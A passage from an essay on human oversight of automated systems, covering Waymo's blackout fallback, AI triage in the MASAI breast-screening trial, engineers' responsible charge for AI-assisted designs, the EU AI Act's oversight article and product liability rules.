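Stopping to ask for help is not a safe fallback if the car blocks an intersection while it waits. Smith argues that a system is properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it is arguably level 3. A level 3 system relies on a human driver to take over when asked, and a robotaxi doesn't have one. Smith wants SAE's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

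Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that if remote staff don't respond, its trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a better fallback because it doesn't depend on an answer. It is harder in a city, where parked cars may fill the kerb and traffic may block the way. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies, similarly notes that the plan depends on the vehicle being able to get off the road without guidance. A robotaxi may therefore need to give up and turn into a side street while it still can.

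The same event could also cut the connection to remote staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman describes the blackout as a warning and wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

### Fewer requests and less human checking

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two main changes. Staff now get an alert when the cars' requests about dead signals suddenly increase. They can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they ask less often. In the invented example, staff who acted on an alert after five minutes would have about 170 cars to deal with, compared with about 620 after 55 minutes, roughly the time Waymo took to suspend the service.

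One objection is that fewer requests mean less human checking when the streets are unusually disorderly. The record of 7,000 crossings doesn't fully answer this. If none of them caused a crash, the rule of three puts the crash rate below about one in 2,300 crossings, which is weak reassurance when a crash could kill a pedestrian. People had also confirmed some of those crossings, so the record doesn't show how safely the cars cross on their own. Police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong.

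A human check doesn't help if it arrives an hour late, and the people doing the checking also make mistakes. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

The most useful number would be the catch rate, the share of unsafe crossings that remote staff prevent. Nobody outside Waymo can estimate it, since all seven companies refused to disclose even how often their staff help. If the staff almost always tell cars to go, and are right to, Waymo loses little by dropping most of the questions. It could check this without blocking a street by showing recordings of crossings to staff and asking what they would have advised.

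Marking a region also carries a wider risk than answering one car, because a wrong mark affects every car in the area. For example, if a truck hides a working signal, a car that expects a blackout might too readily assume the signal is dark. The mark should therefore expire quickly as power returns. With that precaution, it seems justified for cars to ask less at clear intersections, provided they still ask when an officer is directing traffic or the signal is hard to see.

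### What regulators have required since

California DMV rules adopted in April 2026 address several of the failures. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and, when local officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and remote staff must meet new training and licensing standards. Digital Policy Alert lists the emergency provisions as in force from July 1. A federal bill would also cover hotlines and training, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*.

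The DMV's announcement doesn't mention a minimum number of remote staff or a time limit for answering requests from the cars, which began the overload. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the federal government should make sure there are backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both want companies to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. A size threshold suits this problem because a larger fleet can send more requests at once.

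The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and operation in bad weather. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that on November 17 state regulators barred Waymo from California freeways after a series of safety incidents.

Cities have less say, although they bear much of the loss. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it opposed Waymo's expansion, warning that stopped cars could block buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission rejected this objection as outside the scope of its review and approved the expansion in August, after asking Waymo for its procedures in major disruptions (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The Voice of San Francisco quotes city supervisor Bilal Mahmood as saying that San Francisco can't regulate Waymo either. Cities have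 some control through their power to close off an emergency zone, but only once an emergency has started.

### Later disruptions

Waymo's blackout remedy seems to have had no comparable public test since, but other events have stopped many of its cars at once. Heavy traffic after the fireworks on July 4, 2026, stranded dozens of them in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused the service in November after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Marking a blackout region would not have helped in either case.

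Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that the following week Waymo paused all service in San Francisco from 4 am on November 23, before more storms arrived. Riders lost the service, but the company could keep its cars at the depot, where they would block nobody. Earthquakes and substation fires come without a forecast, so the cars would still have to get out of the way after one had begun, possibly with nobody to ask.

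## Breast screening, where a risk score decides how many doctors look

Each Waymo car decided on its own whether to request help, so nobody controlled how many requests came in at once. A breast screening programme can score all its cases before dividing its doctors' time among them. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested such a scheme by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. Neither Meta's automatic code approval nor ExxonMobil's rule for autonomy has had a comparable test.

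### How MASAI divided the work

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, estimates that about 97% of the mammograms are normal.

In MASAI's AI group, a program called Transpara marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program could therefore remove the second reading, but a radiologist still read every examination. Meta's risk score, by contrast, can help a code change skip human review altogether.

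*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That works out to an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured cut in reading workload of 44.2%.

The score helps by directing second readings to the examinations most likely to show cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening. Suppose screening detects cancer in six of every 1,000 women, and 100 of the 1,000 examinations get the top score. About one in 19 of the top-scoring examinations would show a detectable cancer, compared with one in 1,160 of the rest. A second reading takes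 the same time in both groups, but an examination in the top-scoring group is about 60 times as likely to show a detectable cancer.

### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
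|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got no false alarm) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the scheme if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed fairly narrowly. An 18% increase would mean one extra interval cancer for about every 3,200 women screened.

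The trial is therefore good evidence that the scheme does not miss many more cancers than two radiologists do, but weaker evidence that it misses fewer. The rates in the table correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers in the group screened under the scheme and 93 in the group read by two radiologists. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

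MASAI also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it doesn't show that one radiologist would be enough without the program's marks. But it measures the combined effect of the whole scheme, including any tendency of radiologists to look less carefully when they know the AI has rated an image low-risk. A laboratory test of the AI's accuracy would miss that effect.

### Why interval cancers are the important test

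A missed cancer looks like a correct "normal" result on the day of the screening. Sensitivity can rise even if the number of missed cancers doesn't fall. In MASAI, the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers hadn't fallen.

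The next screening might have found some of those extra cancers anyway, in which case the women probably benefited from earlier treatment. Others may be over-detected, meaning they would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test because finding more harmless cancers doesn't reduce them. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread locally (38 against 48), though they present these counts as descriptive rather than as proof.

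Some interval cancers grow after the screening, so not all of them are mistakes. In a Swiss programme, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that radiologists looking back at the earlier images could see nothing abnormal in 68.9% of them. The other 31.1% were potential misses. If the same share applied to MASAI's control group, about 29 of its 93 interval cancers were avoidable, and a reduction of 11 would be more than a third of those.

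The choice of measure also affects decisions about software updates. A newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the old version. A team that looked only at the first figure would conclude that the update had made misses less likely.

Engineers seldom have a measure like interval cancers. When a pump fails early, its owner may blame gas or sand and never learn that a reviewer overlooked a sizing error. A software fault may never appear, or nobody may trace it to the change that caused it. A missed breast cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years, and doctors can then compare it with the earlier image. Counting interval cancers is slow, but the trial could do it the same way in both groups.

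### When no radiologist reads the image

A more autonomous arrangement lets the AI report normal images on its own. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026. Nobody read the images that Transpara classified as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Compared with standard double reading, workload fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but the share called back for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more recalls for each additional cancer.

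Those detection figures can't show how many cancers were in the unread images. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian estimate, based on 30,724 past examinations, that a similar scheme would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. At six cancers per 1,000 women, that is one missed cancer for about every 6,200 women. The estimate doesn't include cancers that the radiologists also missed.

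In September 2026, Vara received the first European certificate for breast screening software that clears normal images without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must still read each image the software doesn't clear. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main study behind the product, PRAIM, tested AI-supported double reading rather than AI clearing images alone. Among 463,094 women in Germany, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

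Vara relies heavily on a monitoring system called ATMON. It tracks each site's equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden problem, such as a new X-ray machine that changes the images. A gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to detect. A site would need about 24,000 examinations, or about a year's worth at an average PRAIM site, to distinguish a drop from six detected cancers per 1,000 to five from chance variation.

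The fallback also needs enough radiologists. If the AI cleared 60% of images and two radiologists read the rest, a return to full reading would multiply the radiologists' work by 2.5. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month, so a faulty update could force many sites back to full reading at once. A mammogram can wait for days, unlike a robotaxi in an intersection, but a programme that had cut its staff could not keep up for long.

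Some images never get an AI score. In a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) from being sent to the AI. The AI then excluded 10.4% of the remaining examinations because they did not meet its criteria. Unscored images should go to two radiologists by default, and a programme has to plan its staffing to include them.

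A more cautious option is to replace only one of the two readers. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports that in a large NHS study, one radiologist plus Google's AI found more invasive cancers than two radiologists, with fewer false positives. However, a third expert had to settle disagreements more often, which reduces the work saved. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test of this arrangement with 700,000 women at 30 sites. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

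### Learning when to defer to a doctor

MASAI used a fixed cutoff on the AI's score. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023, instead learns from past cases when the AI is likely to be more accurate than a clinician, an application of learning to defer. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence that disease was present, the clinician's opinion, and the correct diagnosis (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). A few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC then accepts the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

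On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual workflow without missing any more cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. But nobody used it on patients in this research. Clinicians may read cases differently when they know they receive only the difficult ones, and their past opinions can't show how.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, got mixed results when they tested the approach on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

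The best system did equally well when given only the name of the condition, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, without the image or the AI's answer. This suggests that a fixed rule for each category of work may provide most of the benefit, although such a large gain on 324 images needs to be replicated. Sun and colleagues combined the radiologists' opinions into one, so the results don't describe any individual doctor.

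Studies of deferral must also count the errors among cases the AI decides without human review. In one simulation in *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026), the system sent a larger share of cancers than of harmless findings to human review, but it did not send 46 cancers that it had classified as harmless.

An AI's estimate of its own reliability could help with this choice, but test results depend on the mix of cases. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that gives radiologists such an estimate. The system had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. In ordinary screening, someone who called every image normal would be right more than 99% of the time. The test cases must therefore have included a much higher proportion of cancers, so the 94.6% figure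 can't be used to decide which screening images to leave unread.

### What regulators allow

European programmes may now use Vara's system to clear normal images, but only where national guidelines permit it. MedTech Dive reports that the software is in Class IIb, which covers medium- to high-risk devices. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in medical devices, but not until August 2, 2028, according to The Next Web.

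The US Food and Drug Administration's order for one class of image-analysis software describes it as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. But the agency has allowed autonomous diagnosis elsewhere. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them.

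An outside regulator is useful here because the programme saves radiologists' time, while a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed bears most of the harm.

### Could engineers run a similar trial?

Screening is unusually well suited to a randomised trial because it has many similar cases, a fairly stable population and outcomes that doctors eventually learn. Each missed cancer also directly harms one patient, so the average rate of missed cancers is a reasonable measure of total harm.

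The precision of such a trial depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of cases. MASAI had about 175 interval cancers. In the safer half of Meta's code, about one change in 2,600 caused an incident, so a trial would need roughly 455,000 changes to produce 175 incidents. RADAR has already reviewed more than that. If one in ten pumps failed early, a trial would need 1,750 wells, which only a large operator or several working together could provide.

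A bigger obstacle is how long a trial takes. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. By then, Transpara had a newer version, and companies replace the models behind coding agents much more often. One solution is to run the trial permanently, for example by sending a random 5% of low-risk changes for full human review. Each new model would then have a comparison group from its first day, though it would still take a long time to collect enough rare failures to compare.

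Bridge design can't be tested this way, because nobody can randomly assign hundreds of similar bridges to one reviewer or two. A mistake may also stay hidden for decades if the structure is stronger than it needs to be. Faults in a chip show up sooner, but one design has only a few, and the next design may be very different. Engineers can still test parts of the process that repeat, such as checking the hundreds of connections in a steel frame. They could plant errors in the calculations, randomly assign each calculation to one or two reviewers, and count the errors that get through. That would show how well reviewers find planted errors, but not whether everyone had misunderstood the ground under the bridge.

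## The licensed engineer's seal and the law on who answers for errors

Because bridges can't be tested in randomised trials, US states require a licensed engineer to direct the design, put a personal seal on the final drawings and answer for them. When an AI agent has done most of the design, the protection this gives depends on whether the engineer could realistically have caught the agent's mistakes.

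### What an engineer must do before sealing

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, writes templates that states can adopt. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines **responsible charge** as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), engineers may seal only work that was under their responsible charge. They must be able to document that:

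1. the client made the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm;
2. the engineer supervised the preparation and had input before the document was complete;
3. the engineer reviewed the final version;
4. the engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

Supervising the preparation is the hardest of these to do with an AI agent. Suppose an agent designs a footbridge overnight and an engineer checks the finished drawings in the morning. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) holds in *Responsible Charge* that reviewing documents afterwards, without involvement in the design, is not enough. The agent would have to stop for the engineer at the main engineering decisions, for example after choosing the loads and again after choosing the foundations. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the engineer could be a collaborator or a consultant, but not an observer,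 and probably not an approver who sees only the finished design.

This is stricter than EASA's rule of thumb for AI tools, which a full independent check of the output can satisfy. The stricter rule makes sense because a finished drawing shows the foundation the agent chose but may not show the soil assumption behind that choice. An engineer who discussed the assumption at the start knows to check it.

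The NCEES Model Rules let an engineer take over a design from a colleague who has become unavailable. The new engineer must perform all the professional work, including calculations and research into building codes, and can reuse only work such as drafting. NCEES wrote this rule for human predecessors, but it would also be sensible for an engineer who receives a complete design from an AI agent, although it would cancel much of the time saved by using the agent.

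A digital signature must be under the engineer's sole control, and it becomes invalid if anyone changes the document. An AI agent therefore shouldn't be able to sign, and if it edits a sealed drawing, the engineer has to review and sign the new version.

What it means to answer for a design varies by state. A licensing board can discipline an engineer who seals work improperly, but compensation is a separate matter. Section 6703 of the California Business and Professions Code defines responsible charge without referring to financial liability, whereas Chapter 330-X-2 of the Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work in its definition. Many states also exempt manufacturers' in-house engineers from licensing, so a new chip usually reaches customers without an engineer's seal.

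### The ethics case on AI-assisted design

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI tools for both jobs without telling the client. One of the tools was drafting software that the engineer had never used before.

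| | Report | Design documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | A first draft, based on the client's information | Preliminary plans and specifications |
| What A checked | Key facts against journal articles, and the wording for copied text | A cursory review, with some changes to suit the site |
| What the client found | Minor edits needed, otherwise satisfactory | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local rules required |
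| The board's view of the checking | Thorough enough | Inadequate, so A was not in responsible charge |

The board did not object to using AI in itself. It compared the tool to an intern, whose supervisor should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results. A had done enough of this for the report but not for the plans. The board still found the report partly unethical, because A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.

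The board reached similar conclusions about older software. In Case 90-6, it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design if they directed and controlled the work. In Case 98-3, it criticised an engineer who bought a CD-ROM that promised to make highway design easy for beginners, then offered design services without the necessary experience. Engineer A, by contrast, was competent to check the plans but didn't do so properly.

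The AI wrote the whole first draft of the report and A reviewed it afterwards, which seems close to what NSPE's definition of responsible charge rules out. A had monitored the site for over a year and refined the prompts, which was perhaps enough involvement, but the board did not explain how much is needed. The board's opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. In its discussion, the board treated the AI's contribution as large enough to warrant telling the client, but it concluded that A had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it.

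In this case, the client noticed the missing safety features. A client without technical staff might have built from the plans.

### What licensing boards ask for

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers should check that its output is complete and accurate, and should not use it for work they aren't already competent to do. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate.

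North Carolina's licensing board issued its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025. Under the guidelines, an engineer must be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program. The engineer should also verify the input data and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks.

Being able to reproduce a result is a good test of competence, because an engineer who couldn't do the calculation is unlikely to recognise a wrong answer. But it doesn't show that the engineer checked this answer. The test is also hard to apply to some tools. If software compares 10,000 layouts for a steel frame, no engineer could repeat the search by hand. An engineer could still independently check that the chosen frame is strong enough, and the board could reasonably accept that.

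NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) reports that delegates adopted a national position statement on AI in August 2025. The statement calls for independent checks before anyone uses AI output and for records of the methods, data and assumptions. It also encourages state boards to write their own rules. In January 2026, Idaho's board sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but said it was not part of Idaho law. The board had noticed a national increase in the use of AI to produce plans and technical analyses.

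NCEES is also considering a change to its definition of the seal, which the 2023 Model Law describes only as a symbol, image or list of information. Its directors have endorsed a motion to add that the seal represents the engineer's responsible control of the document (*Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting*, 2026).

These rules mostly concern the individual engineer, but the firm decides how much time that engineer has. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) argues that engineering firms must manage their organisation as well as the technology. In Case 24-2, for example, nobody had replaced the retired reviewer.

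### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act places duties on the developer of a high-risk AI system, not only on the person who supervises it. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

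Article 14's list of controls is more useful than a signature requirement because it covers what a reviewer needs to do the job. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A system could provide every control on the list and still produce decisions faster than anyone could check them.

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the same regulation moved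 machinery to a "sectoral approach", which leaves most of the requirements for AI inside machines to machinery law.

Article 14 would probably not cover an AI tool that designs bridges, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include design software. The list does include AI used as a safety component in running a water supply. A system that controls a water network could therefore need human oversight under the Act even if the software that designed the network does not.

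### Who can claim compensation in Europe

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives an injured person a right to compensation, which the AI Act does not. It treats software as a product and covers products that enter the market or first go into use after December 8, 2026. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if nobody was careless. A company that builds an agent for its own plant counts as the manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its supplier isn't acting commercially.

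Only people, not companies, can claim compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim may be able to take over the victim's claim. The table gives examples in which defective AI software caused the harm.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A footbridge collapses and injures a pedestrian | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| A badly designed tank leaks and ruins a family's car | Yes |
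| An agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes a car rental company's bookings | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A wrongly sized pump fails in an oil well | No, because the property is only for professional use |

The directive therefore covers the injuries that a bridge or a robotaxi could cause, but excludes most of the losses from deleted databases and failed pumps. The contract between the vendor and its customer will usually determine who pays for those losses.

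A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An outsider would find this very hard to prove about an AI model, so the directive makes it easier in several ways:

- **Access to evidence.** If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
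- **Broken rules and obvious faults.** The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- **Typical damage.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

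The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can't avoid liability because the defect arrived in a later software update under its control, and it can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

Suppose an agent designs the footbridge for too small a crowd, an engineer seals the drawings without noticing, and the bridge collapses. If the software was defective, the engineer's mistake does not reduce what its manufacturer owes an injured pedestrian. But the manufacturer could argue that the software wasn't defective, because the instructions told a qualified engineer to check every design. The court must consider both the instructions and how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. If the manufacturer knows that most users barely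 look at designs before approving them, its argument is much weaker. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this point.

Time limits are another weakness for long-lasting structures. A claim generally expires ten years after the product entered the market, but a design error in a bridge can stay hidden for longer.

### Accountability or a moral crumple zone?

ASCE (2024), the policy of the American Society of Civil Engineers, supports keeping responsibility with a person and holds that AI can't replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer. The main argument for this view is that an engineer who could lose their licence has a strong reason to refuse an unsafe design, even if the employer is in a hurry. The Model Rules also require engineers to notify the client or employer, and any appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement and endangers the public.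 Without a named engineer, the firm, the software vendor and the model's developer could each blame the others, and each would have less reason to pay for checking because it would expect to bear only part of the loss.

This arrangement can create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed.

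An engineer who could lose their licence may try harder, but can still miss errors for lack of information or time. Suppose an engineer spends ten hours on each design and seals 200 a year. If 5% of designs contain a serious error and the engineer catches 80% of those, the engineer seals two faulty designs a year. Suppose the firm then adopts an AI agent and expects the same engineer to seal 2,000 designs a year, with an hour for each. If the error rate stays at 5% but the catch rate falls to 30%, the engineer seals 70 faulty designs a year.

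These numbers are invented, and the agent might make fewer errors. If only 1% of its designs were faulty, 14 would get through. The public would be slightly safer, since 0.7% of sealed designs would be faulty instead of 1%, but the engineer would be responsible for seven times as many failures. A system can therefore improve safety and still be unfair to the engineer who seals its work.

It is fair to hold Engineer A responsible, because A could have checked the plans properly and chose not to. It is much less fair to blame an engineer whose employer allowed one hour for a check that takes ten. It would also be unwise to expect that engineer to catch most of the errors, given how many dangerous commands paid testers approved in Anthropic's experiment.

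### Sharing the responsibility

**Developer liability** gives the company that can improve the software a reason to do so. The European directive imposes some of this liability. NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This is harder to justify for the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know that someone will use it to design a bridge, than for a company that sells a bridge-design tool. Developers can't inspect the site, so the engineer should remain responsible for information such as the soil conditions.

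Insurance makes victims more likely to receive compensation and spreads a loss that could ruin one engineer. It can also weaken the incentive to check, unless insurers charge less to firms with good review records. Insurers will find it difficult to set the right price until they have seen enough claims involving AI. In Europe, insurers that pay victims may be able to recover money from the software's manufacturer, which would give them a reason to find out which tools cause the most losses.

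A limit on how much work one engineer may seal deals most directly with the shortage of time for review. US laboratory rules already limit a person examining cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours. For engineering, a limit based on review hours would work better than a simple count, because a hospital takes much more checking than a garden wall. More hours would be required where a failure could kill people. A firm could test whether the hours are sufficient by planting known errors in some designs, and reduce an engineer's workload if the engineer misses too many.
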